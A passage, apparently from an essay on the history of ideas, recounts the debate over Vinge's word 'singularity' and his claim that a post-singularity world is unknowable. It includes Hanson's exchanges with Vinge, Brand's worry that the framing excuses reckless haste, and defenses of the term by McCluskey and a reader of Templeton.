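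Vinge did not defend them. He replied that he enjoyed speculating about superhuman minds, and that if the takeoff was slow, doing so would be "a matter of life and death". Hanson was soon mostly satisfied that Vinge did not mean "unknowable" literally, but noted that Vinge "for some reason still likes to use that word". In a later interview with Jayme Lynn Blaschke, Vinge again called the world after the singularity "intrinsically unknowable to people on our side", and people who read only that interview would not have known that he had qualified the claim elsewhere.

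Nobody has measured how many people the word put off. Bostrom, Hanson and Sandberg reported their own experience of a small community, and all three kept working on the subject, as did many others. Brand described a different harm. He wrote that if people treat the world a few decades away as unknowable, haste "switches from a vice to a virtue", and they praise as decisive what they would once have called reckless. He gave no figures either, but his worry applies to companies racing to build AI as well as to people who write about it.

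There is also a case for keeping the image. McCluskey disliked the word "singularity" but thought the idea jolted people out of assuming that the future would be a straight-line continuation of the past. "Fog" might not do this, because the future has always been hard to see. In the message Hanson passed on, Vinge said "horizon" had one advantage over his own term, since it implied that change would continue afterwards. One of Templeton's readers, an Esperantist who knew how hard it is to change a language, defended "singularity" on the grounds that people needed a pronounceable label that nobody had taken, and could learn what it meant.
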